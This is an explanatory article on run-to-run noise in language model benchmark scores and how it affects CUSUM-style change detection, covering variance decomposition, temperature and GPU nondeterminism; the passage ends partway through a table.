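# Run-to-run noise in language model evaluation scores and its effect on detecting change

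## What does a change-point test on evaluation scores compute, and what does it assume?

A change-point test is a statistical method for telling whether a difference between repeated evaluation scores reflects a change in the system or only run-to-run noise. A language model's score, the average of its marks on a set of questions or tasks, usually varies a little between runs even when the model and the questions stay the same. This noise is a nuisance in a single published result, but a much bigger problem when a system is tested repeatedly to detect change, because a five-point gain may mean that the system has learned something or may be only noise. The best-known change-point test, the CUSUM, began in factory inspection in the 1950s.

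### Probe sets, sessions and scores

A probe set is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, that an evaluator gives to a system repeatedly. One run through the whole set is a session, and each session yields one score, here the percentage of items the system gets right. An evaluator who runs a session every Monday has 52 scores after a year and wants to know whether the system changed during that time.

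*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists some of the ways a deployed model changes: fine-tuning (further training on new examples), quantization (storing the model's parameters at lower precision), distillation into another model, a new system prompt, and more reinforcement learning. A customer who reaches the model only through the provider's servers cannot inspect it for these changes. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, notes that the users, the prompts and the documents that a system looks things up in can also change, which can happen even when the model stays the same.

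Some systems also learn after release, either because the developer keeps training them or because they save notes to a memory and read them later. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated groups of five agents with such memories, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents questioned one another on 50 questions, 10 of which had answers that changed over time. On those 10, agents that did not revise what they had stored fell to about 20 percent, which is chance level, while agents that took in newer answers did substantially better. Results from a test on the first day would soon have been out of date for both groups, even though the underlying model was the same.

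A developer who assesses a learning system once knows only what it could do that day. Probing it repeatedly can show whether it has gained new abilities. A false alarm triggers an unnecessary reassessment, and a missed change leaves a new ability unexamined.

According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), the most common way to monitor a language model product is to score its everyday outputs, often with another language model as the judge. An advantage of using a fixed probe set instead is that the questions stay the same, so a drop in the score cannot come from users asking harder questions.

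### How far an unchanged score wanders

Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the quantity.

Take a probe set of 100 items, and suppose that every answer is an independent draw with a 60 percent chance of being right. The mark for one answer is 1 or 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging 100 independent marks divides the variance by 100, to 0.0024, and the square root of that is 0.049. So the score has a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. When the quantity is an average, as it is here, its standard deviation goes by the name of standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for right-or-wrong marking,

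SE = √( s(1 − s) / n ),

where s is the score as a fraction and n the number of items, and recommends printing the result beside every score.

A standard error of 4.9 points is large compared with the differences that people care about. Even when nothing has changed, about one session in twenty scores at least ten points above or below 60. The difference between two sessions is noisier because both scores vary, and its standard deviation is 4.9 × √2, or 6.9 points. Adding items reduces the standard error slowly, and a session would need 400 items to halve it.

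Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, so his standard error includes variation from the choice of questions as well as from the answers. A probe set reuses the same questions every session, so its scores can vary less between sessions than the formula suggests. The figure of 4.9 is close enough for the arithmetic that follows.

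### The CUSUM by hand

The simplest alarm is the Shewhart chart, an older rule from industrial quality control, which signals when a single observation falls more than three standard deviations from the baseline. On the example probe set, that means a score above 74.7 or below 45.3. A system that has permanently improved by five points will still score inside those limits in most sessions, and the chart does not combine scores across sessions. E. S. Page addressed this in a 1954 *Biometrika* article, "Continuous Inspection Schemes", by adding up the deviations. His method is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum.

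To run one, an evaluator needs a baseline mean (60 here), a baseline standard deviation (4.9), an allowance k and a threshold h. After each session the evaluator does the following:

1. Standardise the score: subtract the baseline mean and divide by the baseline standard deviation. Call the result z.
2. Subtract k from z.
3. Add what remains to the running sum, which starts at zero.
4. If the sum has gone below zero, set it back to zero.
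5. If the sum exceeds h, signal a change.

In one line, with C for the running sum and t for the session,

C(t) = max( 0, C(t − 1) + z(t) − k ).

Evaluators usually set k to half the shift they want to catch quickly, measured in standard deviations. With k = 0.5, the target is a shift of one standard deviation, which here is 4.9 points. A common threshold for this k is h = 5.

In the eight invented sessions below, the system's true accuracy is 60 percent for the first three and then improves. Each step is rounded to two decimals.

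| Session | Score | z | z − k | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 57 | −0.61 | −1.11 | 0 (reset from −1.00) |
| 3 | 62 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0 (reset from −0.09) |
| 4 | 68 | 1.63 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 65 | 1.02 | 0.52 | 1.65 |
| 6 | 70 | 2.04 | 1.54 | 3.19 |
| 7 | 66 | 1.22 | 0.72 | 3.91 |
| 8 | 69 | 1.84 | 1.34 | 5.25 |

The alarm comes at session 8. The highest score in the table, 70, is about two standard deviations above the baseline, and a Shewhart chart would not have raised an alarm at any session. In points, the allowance is 2.45, so only a score above 62.45 increases the sum, and the alarm comes once the sum since the last reset exceeds 24.5.

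After an alarm, we can estimate when the change happened by counting back to the last zero, which puts it after session 3. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial monitoring, gives a formula for estimating the size of the change. In this case, the formula amounts to averaging the scores since that zero, which gives 67.6. Such an estimate tends to be too high, because alarms are most likely when noise pushes in the same direction as the change.

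The reset at zero keeps a long period without change from delaying detection. Without it, the sum would fall by half a unit per session on average while nothing changed, reaching about −50 after 100 sessions. A shift of one standard deviation would then raise the sum by only half a unit per session on average, so it would take about another 100 sessions to get back to zero. TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* describes the procedure as a series of separate tests, with a new one starting each time the sum returns to zero.

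Subtracting k looks like a rule of thumb, but there is a derivation behind it. In the general form that Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out, each step adds the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how probable the new observation is after the change divided by how probable it is before. For two normal curves with standard deviation 1, one with mean 0 and the other with mean 1, that ratio is

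log [ exp(−(z − 1)²/2) / exp(−z²/2) ] = z − ½.

So the hand calculation with k = 0.5 is a likelihood-ratio test for a shift of one standard deviation. The expected step is −0.5 before such a shift and +0.5 after it. The test still works for shifts of other sizes, but it is not the best one available for them.

The test described so far detects only improvement. To detect a decline as well, the evaluator keeps a second sum with the sign of z reversed and signals a change when either sum exceeds h.

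### Average run length and detection delay

Two numbers describe how well an alarm rule performs. The average run length is the mean number of sessions before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and it should be long. The detection delay is the number of sessions between a real change and the alarm, and it should be short. (In the table of invented scores the alarm falls on the fifth session after the change. Some authors count from the first changed session and would say four.)

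Both numbers depend on the threshold. SAS, the statistics software company, publishes tables of average run lengths for one-sided CUSUMs. The extract below is for k = 0.5, with the shifts converted to points on the example probe set.

| Threshold h | Sessions to a false alarm, no change | Sessions to detect 0.5 SD (2.45 points) | Sessions to detect 1 SD (4.9 points) | Sessions to detect 2 SD (9.8 points) |
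|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 17 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 335 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 51 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, then, a one-sided CUSUM runs for roughly 930 sessions on average before it raises a false alarm. At one session a week that is almost eighteen years. Watching for declines too halves the figure, to 465. The exchange rate is generous: going from h = 4 to h = 5 nearly triples the time between false alarms and costs two extra sessions of delay for a shift of one standard deviation. Small shifts remain expensive at any threshold. A gain of two and a half points takes 38 weekly sessions to surface at h = 5, most of a year. (For settings outside the tables there are approximate formulas.)

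An average run length of 930 means that a false alarm takes 930 sessions to appear on average, but one can come much sooner. Under ideal conditions false alarms arrive at a nearly constant rate, which leaves roughly a 10 percent chance of one within the first 100 sessions. The figure 1/930 is a rate per session, and TU Berlin warns against confusing it with the error probability of any one decision. Because these rates add up across systems, a laboratory that follows 50 systems with 50 separate CUSUMs should expect a false alarm in one of them about every 19 rounds of testing.

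Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a simulated series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. On the example probe set, that rise would be half a point, too small to see in a plot. On that one series, their CUSUM detected the change 60 observations after it occurred. Half the threshold would have detected it sooner, but it also produced a false alarm at observation 112.

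*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the CUSUM with the Shewhart chart for detecting changes in either direction. On average, the Shewhart chart gives a false alarm every 370 observations and takes 44 to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the CUSUM gives a false alarm every 465 and takes about 10. The Shewhart chart is faster for a shift of three standard deviations, taking 2.0 observations against the CUSUM's 2.6, so factories often run both charts together. The chapter also describes a "headstart", which Lucas and Crosier proposed in 1982 for the period just after an alarm and a repair. The sum starts at h/2 instead of zero, which cuts the average delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35 but reduces the average run length before a false alarm only from 465 to 430. An evaluator who has just reassessed a system and is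 not quite sure of the result is in much the same position as a factory that has just made a repair.

Lorden showed in 1971 that, as the permitted false-alarm rate approaches zero, no other procedure with the same rate has, to first order, a shorter worst-case average detection delay than the CUSUM. Later work made the result exact. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known.

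### Finished series and repeated looks

A CUSUM runs online, processing each score as it arrives and using only the scores so far to decide whether a change has occurred. Offline methods look for breaks in a series that is already complete. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies one to a language model's training checkpoints, the copies saved at successive stages of training. It measures how far apart the model places acceptable and unacceptable sentences at each checkpoint. A program then cuts the finished series into segments so that each segment fits a simple model as closely as possible, with an optional penalty for every extra cut. In practice, it splits the series at the best single point, then repeats the process on the pieces. Offline methods can use the data on both sides of a break, which makes the break easier to locate, but they find it only after the series is complete.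 An evaluator who wants to reassess a system soon after it changes therefore needs an online method.

A single before-and-after comparison is simpler than either. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses this approach, querying the model once to establish a reference, querying it again later, and testing the hypothesis that the model's parameters are the same both times. If the parameters have not changed, a test at the 5 percent level will still report a change in 5 percent of such comparisons, which is an acceptable error rate when making only one.

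An ordinary significance test fails when someone repeats it every week and stops at the first positive result. Twenty independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect in a routine for monitoring a judge, which is a model that scores another model's output. The routine, which the paper calls the de facto industry practice, compares the judge's scores with human labels over a rolling window of recent cases and reruns a 5 percent test whenever a new case comes in. It raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the streams in which nothing changed. In streams that did contain a change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change.

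A CUSUM also checks for a change after every session, but its average run length accounts for these repeated checks. It will still raise a false alarm eventually, whatever the threshold. E-processes can replace the likelihood ratio inside a CUSUM. They are running measures of evidence that an analyst can check at any time without pushing the false-alarm rate above its limit.

### What the run lengths take for granted

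The figure of 930 sessions applies to an ideal series of scores, in which the sessions are independent, the variance is known and constant, the scores roughly follow a bell-shaped normal (Gaussian) curve, and the baseline mean changes only if the system does.

Independence means that the error in this week's score does not help predict the error in next week's. The CUSUM depends heavily on this because it keeps a running sum, and chance excesses cancel out only if a high score is no more likely to follow another high score than to follow a low one. A fault in the marking program that lasts three weeks raises three scores in a row, and the sum climbs just as it would after a real improvement. Industrial practice treats such dependence as an exception. iTeh's *Control charts*, an outline of an international standard on CUSUM charts, puts serial dependence and outliers under "special situations".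 Xie, by contrast, takes dependence to be the normal case for language models.

Step 1 of the recipe assumes that the evaluator knows the standard deviation it divides by. SigmaXL, a statistics software vendor, makes the same assumption in its run-length calculator and says this is unlikely to hold. If the true standard deviation is 6 points and the evaluator uses 4.9, every z is too large, which has the same effect as setting both h and k nearly a fifth lower than intended. The variance of a percentage also changes with the percentage. By Miller's formula, when a system improves from 60 to 90 percent on 100 items, its standard error falls from 4.9 points to 3.0.

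For noise from independent answers, the normal curve seems the safest of the four assumptions, because an average of 100 right-or-wrong marks follows it closely. The same argument doesn't cover server faults or marking errors, which can also change a score. On the example probe set, a single score of 87 lifts the sum from zero past h = 5. Under the normal curve, a score that high would occur about twice in a hundred million sessions, so the run-length tables give it almost no weight. If faults or marking errors produce one every few hundred sessions, they affect the false-alarm rate more than all the ordinary noise does.

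The assumption of a fixed baseline is the hardest one for a learning system to meet. Helm and colleagues set fixed control limits using iterations 100 to 300 of their simulation. As the agents kept exchanging answers and updating their memories, as they were meant to, the monitored quantity drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 iterations mostly avoided this. The evidence comes from a simulation, and the researchers used a Shewhart-type chart to track a summary of how the agents' answers shifted over time, not a test score. But a CUSUM with a fixed baseline is at least as vulnerable, because it adds up the same drift at every session.

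Sometimes the data have no stable period to use as a baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied CUSUMs to long dialogues with language models and found that the decline began at the first turn, before any reference period. In a version of the experiment without this background decline, where the only drift was one the researchers had scheduled, they applied a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini to two other models without changing it. Within 33 turns, the rule detected the drift in 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

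## How much does a score vary because answers are sampled and questions are few?

The standard error of 4.9 points in the CUSUM example includes variation from both the choice of questions and the sampling of answers. When the questions stay the same, scores usually vary less than that between sessions, sometimes much less, and a CUSUM needs the smaller figure.

### Temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number u for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these numbers into probabilities and draws the next token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is:

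probability of token j = exp(u_j / T) / Σ exp(u_m / T), summing over all tokens m.

Suppose that at temperature T = 1 a model has only two possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31, and at T = 0.2 they become 0.88 and 0.12. In the limit as T approaches zero, the software always picks the more likely token, which is called greedy decoding. In a long answer, sampling one different token early on can change the rest of the reasoning, so an unchanged model can solve a problem one week and fail it the next.

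### Splitting the variance of a mark

Each item then works like a biased coin. The system gets item i right with probability p_i, and the average of these probabilities over all items is p̄. The score for one answer to item i has a variance of p_i(1 − p_i).

Now pick an item at random and mark one answer to it. The mark is 1 with probability p̄ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p̄(1 − p̄), which splits exactly into two parts:

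p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (p_i − p̄)² + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

total variance = item variance + sampling variance.

The item variance equals the average of p_i² minus p̄², and the sampling variance equals p̄ minus the average of p_i². Their sum is p̄ − p̄² because the averages of p_i² cancel. This is an instance of the law of total variance.

If a system has a 95 percent chance of success on each of 50 items in a 100-item probe set and a 25 percent chance on each of the other 50, its expected score is 60, as in the earlier example.

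| Source | Variance of one mark | Standard deviation of a 100-item score |
|---|---|---|
| Items (each p_i lies 0.35 from the mean) | 0.1225 | 3.5 points |
| Sampling (average of 0.0475 and 0.1875) | 0.1175 | 3.4 points |
| Total | 0.24 | 4.9 points |

If the evaluator drew 100 new items for every session, the scores would have a standard deviation of 4.9 points. With the same 100 items each time, the standard deviation is only 3.4, because the mix of easy and hard items doesn't change. The choice of items may have made the baseline a few points too high or too low, but it shifts every session's score by the same amount, so the error cancels when the evaluator compares sessions.

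Two systems with the same average score can differ in how much their scores vary from sampling. A system with a 60 percent chance of solving each item has no item variance, and its session scores have the full standard deviation of 4.9 points. A system that always solves the same 60 items and always fails the other 40 also averages 60, but its score does not vary between sessions.

If an evaluator divides by a standard deviation of 4.9 points when the true value between sessions is 3.4, the CUSUM almost never gives a false alarm but takes about ten sessions to detect a gain of 4.9 points. Dividing by 3.4 and resetting the threshold to allow one false alarm in about 930 sessions cuts the delay to about six sessions, according to the standard approximation for run lengths.

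### What Wang measured

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimated item noise and sampling noise on real benchmarks from millions of marked answers. Wang calls item noise "data noise" and sampling noise "prediction noise". For two models that have answered the same questions, Wang takes the difference between their marks on each question and splits the variance of that difference into an item part and a sampling part. Wang's all-pairs method does this for every pair of models on a benchmark.

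Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. According to Miller, it reduces the variance of the difference between two scores by twice the covariance of the models' success probabilities, divided by the number of items. Pairing therefore removes more item noise the more similar the two models are in which items they find easy. It doesn't remove sampling noise, because the two models' answers are sampled independently.

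Wang found that in a paired comparison, sampling noise is usually larger than the remaining item noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the item part of the standard error was typically less than half the sampling part. It was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same copy of a model and were tested on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A monitor makes a similar comparison, since a system before and after an update is also a pair of very similar models. If the system has not changed between two sessions, the item part is exactly zero and the variance of the difference between its scores is twice the sampling variance.

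The table gives Wang's figures, in points, for models that solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per item | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

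(The 11 is calculated from unrounded values. Wang's table gives 12, which comes from doubling the rounded 6.) A true difference of exactly the size in the last column would reach significance only about half the time, so detecting a difference reliably requires a larger one. For the same two models on the same 164 problems, the gap needed for significance can be 11 points or 3 points, depending only on how the evaluator collects and analyses the answers.

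Wang also found that, for models with average accuracy p, a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p fits the spread of success probabilities across a benchmark well. The distribution is U-shaped, with many items near 0 or 1 and few in between. Under it, the sampling variance is exactly half of p(1 − p), so the standard error for a session on fixed items is the binomial standard error divided by √2, or 3.5 points for 100 items at 60 percent. The half-and-half example above is therefore close to what the fitted distribution predicts.

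The curve probably overstates the sampling variance for a single model, though. Wang pooled the answers of models with similar accuracy before fitting it, and pooling pulls the item probabilities towards the middle. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou (2026) kept 16 models separate and ran each five times on 99 programming problems with two prompts. For the median model, sampling made up only about a quarter of the total variance, so the session standard deviation was about half the binomial figure. Across the 16 models, the share ranged from about 5 to about 40 percent. Both studies cover only right-or-wrong marking, and Zhou used one benchmark at one temperature.

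### Turning the temperature down

Lowering the temperature reduces sampling noise, but it does not always reduce the total variance of a score. On CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code, Wang found that the total was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2. At 0.2, the variance from sampling answers was smaller, but the variance from the choice of questions was larger.

Miller advises against changing the temperature merely to reduce noise, and shows why with true-or-false questions whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at T = 1. The item variance is then 1/12 and the sampling variance is 1/6. Greedy decoding rounds every probability to 0 or 1, which eliminates the sampling variance but triples the item variance to 1/4. It can also shift the average score. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average is 67 percent at T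 = 1 and 75 percent under greedy decoding.

His argument concerns inference from a sample of questions to the wider population, and larger item variance does not affect a monitor with fixed items in the same way. At temperature zero, such a monitor instead loses sensitivity. An update that raises the chance of success on such a question from 55 to 95 percent changes neither the greedy answer nor the score, while one that raises it from 49 to 51 percent changes the answer from wrong to right. Scores at temperature zero also vary from run to run because of how servers carry out the computation.

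### The price of reusing the questions

The gain measured on a fixed set of items may differ from the gain over all questions of that kind. Suppose an update raises the chance of success from 25 to 95 percent on 10 of 100 items and does nothing for the rest. The expected score rises by 7 points, and with enough sessions the evaluator can be practically certain of that gain on these items. But the items are only a sample. The gains have a standard deviation of 21 points across items, so the standard error of the average gain is 2.1 points, and the gain over all questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 11 points. More sessions with the same items will not narrow that range.

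In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) trained a small model on its own majority answers to 83 competition problems. They then tested it on the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. They averaged over 32 answers per problem, which removed most of the sampling noise. The trained model beat the original by 7.0 points on the 2024 problems and by 2.5 points on the 2025 problems. They estimated the uncertainty with the bootstrap, redrawing the 30 problems at random from the set, with repeats, 10,000 times. The 95 percent interval ran from 3.3 to 11.0 points for 2024 and from −1.9 to 6.8 for 2025. Because the 2025 interval includes zero, someone monitoring the model with that exam alone might have reported no change, even though the 2024 exam showed a clear improvement.

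Researchers can easily quote the wrong error bar. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process images and video, ran one model three times and found standard deviations below half a point on every task it measured. It warns readers not to use those figures to judge whether two models differ, because repeated runs use the same items and so cannot show item noise. Wang criticises the confidence intervals published for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents working on a command line, because they account only for sampling noise. In Zhou's data, pooling all the repeated answers as if they were independent produced an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

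Item noise is even larger when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has many questions on each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to miss several of them. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. With a fixed probe set, passage difficulty cancels between sessions like any other item effect, but it adds uncertainty when the evaluator generalizes to other passages.

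A system that learns after release can also raise its score on a fixed set of questions, without improving elsewhere, by storing those questions and their answers from earlier sessions. The variance calculation cannot rule this out.

### Few questions, and scores near 0 or 100

The normal curve describes the average of many marks well when the score is in the middle of the scale. It fits less well on small sets. A score on 30 items can only move in steps of 3.3 points, so an evaluator cannot tune a threshold finely, and the run-length tables are only approximate because they assume a continuous score. The distribution also becomes lopsided near the ends of the scale. A system that averages 97 out of 100 can score at most 3 points above its average but can easily score 6 below.

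This matters most for a probe set meant to catch a new ability, because scores on such a set start near zero. If a set has 100 hard items, each with a 1 percent chance of success, the average score is 1 and the standard deviation is also about 1. On a Shewhart chart, a score of 4 or more would then signal a change. An unchanged system would reach that score about once in 740 sessions under the normal approximation, but once in 54 under the exact binomial calculation.

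Miller's confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent quantities approximately follows a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely on small benchmarks. When questions came in groups, the intervals were still unreliable after Miller's correction for grouping.

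The recipe breaks down when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because s(1 − s) is then zero and so is the standard error. *HintMR* (2026), a study of hints for small models, reports that one setting scored 0.00 percent on AIME 2025 over eight runs, with a standard error of 0.00. But a system with a 1 percent chance of solving each problem would also fail all 240 attempts about one time in eleven. A CUSUM that took its baseline standard deviation from those eight runs would divide by zero.

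Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely before the test. For a model that gets 20 questions out of 20 right, both put the lower limit at about 84 percent, whereas Miller's recipe gives an interval from 100 to 100 percent. They accept the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions but decline to say how many questions are enough. The two recommended intervals take almost no computation, so there is little reason to look for a threshold.

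### Repeated runs in 2026

Several groups have run the same test repeatedly and published the results. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic language models, reports three runs of each model per benchmark, with only the random seed (the number that starts the random draws) changed between runs. Almost 90 percent of the results varied by less than a point. On ArabicMMLU, which has roughly 14,000 questions, the standard deviation averaged 0.2 points or less. The least stable benchmark was a set of 100 questions about long documents.

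| Model | Mean score, 100 questions | Standard deviation, three runs | Binomial standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7B | 66.0 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 7B | 66.3 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| 32B | 76.7 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 36B | 74.0 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

The last column comes from Miller's formula. All four models' scores varied less than the formula allows, and their variance averaged 51 percent of the binomial variance. Wang's Beta curve predicts 50 percent, but with three runs per model, a match that close is partly luck.

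AIME, with its 30 problems, is noisier. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) ran each benchmark eight times and reports standard deviations below 5 points on AIME, below 2 on the science questions of GPQA and below 0.5 on everything else. Gkountouras and colleagues' AIME 2024 scores varied by 0.7 to 1.2 points between seeds, even though each score averaged 32 answers per problem. Averaging 32 answers divides sampling noise by √32, or 5.7, so scores based on one answer per problem would have varied by roughly 4 to 7 points.

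Agents' results on longer tasks can vary little from run to run. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of whether models can operate particle-physics software, ran ten models five times each. All five runs had the same outcome in 82.5 percent of model-task combinations. The number of passes out of 28 had an average standard deviation of 0.94, compared with 2.4 for a binomial count with a 70 percent pass rate. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how quickly agents operate a computer, a system called Astra, run at low effort, fully completed 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs and 6 in none. Only 2 tasks changed outcome. Tasks with a success rate of exactly 0 or 1 add no sampling noise, so most of the results on this test stay the same between runs. This gives a steady baseline for detecting change, but tasks that the agent always completes cannot show further improvement.

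### Estimating the noise from a handful of runs

A session standard deviation calculated from only three to five runs of the probe set is a very rough estimate. If scores are normally distributed with a true standard deviation of 3.4 points, an estimate from three runs will fall between 0.5 and 6.6 in 95 percent of cases. With five runs, the range is 1.2 to 5.7. In the Jais results, the 7B model's scores appear to vary twice as much as the 32B model's, but two models with identical noise would show a difference at least that large 40 percent of the time.

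The agent results in *cua-speedrun* show how much a single coincidence can change a standard deviation. *cua-speedrun* reports a score of 90.82 with a standard deviation of 1.79 points. The agent failed only twice on tasks it otherwise completed, and each failure lowered that run's score by 2 points. The reported figures are consistent only if both failures happened in the same run. If they had happened in different runs, the standard deviation would have been 1.10, with the same success rate on every task.

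Marks on individual items give a much better estimate from the same runs. If the system gets item i right c_i times in R runs, then

sampling variance of item i ≈ c_i(R − c_i) / (R(R − 1)).

Adding these up over the n items and dividing by n² gives the variance of a session score. For the agent test, the resulting standard deviation is 1.26 points, regardless of which runs the failures fell in. This method works better than using run averages because it takes into account that each item's answer was a separate draw, information that is lost in averaging. Wang simulated 100 fair coins flipped five times each and found that the variance estimate from run averages was about 500 times as variable as the item-level one. On the probe set with success rates of 95 and 25 percent, the ratio is only about 65, but the item-level method still gives the standard deviation to within about 4 percent, compared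 with about 35 percent for run averages.

Dividing by R − 1 is important when R is small. Dividing by R would make the sampling variance estimated from three runs a third too low, and adding more items would not correct it. The uncorrected estimate of item variance is too high, because each item's observed success rate contains leftover sampling noise. With five runs of the example probe set, the success rates have an expected variance of 0.146 across items, while the true item variance is 0.1225. Subtracting the sampling variance divided by R corrects this. Wang tested the correction on paired MATH500 data with five answers per question and found that, without it, the estimated item noise was off by about 70 percent even with 2,000 questions. Zhou concludes that two or three runs are enough to separate the components, provided the evaluator keeps the item-level marks.

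The item-level estimate depends on the answers within a session being independent. If a server fault or a changed prompt template lowers many item scores at once, the estimate misses this shared error, but the spread of the session scores includes it. An evaluator with a few dozen sessions can therefore calculate both and compare them. If the session scores vary clearly more than the item-level estimate predicts, something other than sampling is shifting many answers within a session together.

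## Why do scores still vary at temperature zero?

Models often give different answers to the same question at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding should make the answer the same every time. In an experiment from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

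### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after every addition, so a total can depend on the order of addition. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. FP16, another 16-bit format, has 11 significant binary digits, and FP32, which takes twice the memory, has 24.

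Each step of a model's computation adds up long lists of products. Kernels, the programs that do this on a graphics processor (GPU), split the sums into pieces so that many cores can work at once. A server also processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split a sum depends on the batch size. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers in a batch of 5 than in a batch of 50, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server.

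A computation is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same numbers whatever else is in its batch. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that serving software can still break batch invariance by choosing between kernels according to the batch. In the paper's test of standard software, changing only the server load changed the model's answer to 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

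An older explanation is that parallel threads each add their result to a running total as soon as they finish, so the order of addition depends on which thread finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) still gives this explanation. Thinking Machines Lab objects that the kernels a model uses to generate text almost never add numbers this way, and that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results.

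Thread timing would produce new noise in every run, even on a server with no other users. If batching is the cause instead, the same request in the same batch always gets the same answer, and the noise depends on what other requests the server is handling.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

A rounding error changes the text only when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent, so greedy decoding picked a different word. After that word, the two answers can differ in method and result.

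*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such near ties are. It defines the margin as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the top two tokens' probabilities. The median margin ranged from 4 to 19 across models, so the top token was usually at least 50 times as likely as the next. But the margin was below 0.1 at about 1 percent of positions. Moving a model in BF16 from one type of GPU to another shifted the margin by a median of 0.063.

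These figures imply that each token has a chance p of roughly 0.3 percent of coming out differently on the second GPU. The chance that an answer of L tokens differs somewhere is then

1 − (1 − p)^L,

which is about 6 percent for 20 tokens, 26 percent for 100 and 95 percent for 1,000. Cooper and colleagues checked this formula against their own results, and its predictions were typically about one and a half times the measured rates.

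A change in the text does not always change the score. The same researchers traced one changed token to a discrepancy of about 0.00000006 in the model's first layer. The discrepancy grew through the later layers until it broke an exact tie between candidate tokens, but the final answer was the same on all three types of GPU.

### Reasoning problems on twelve configurations

To measure the effect on scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the 12 configurations, in points, for one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model.

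| Model | Benchmark | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | AIME 2024 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
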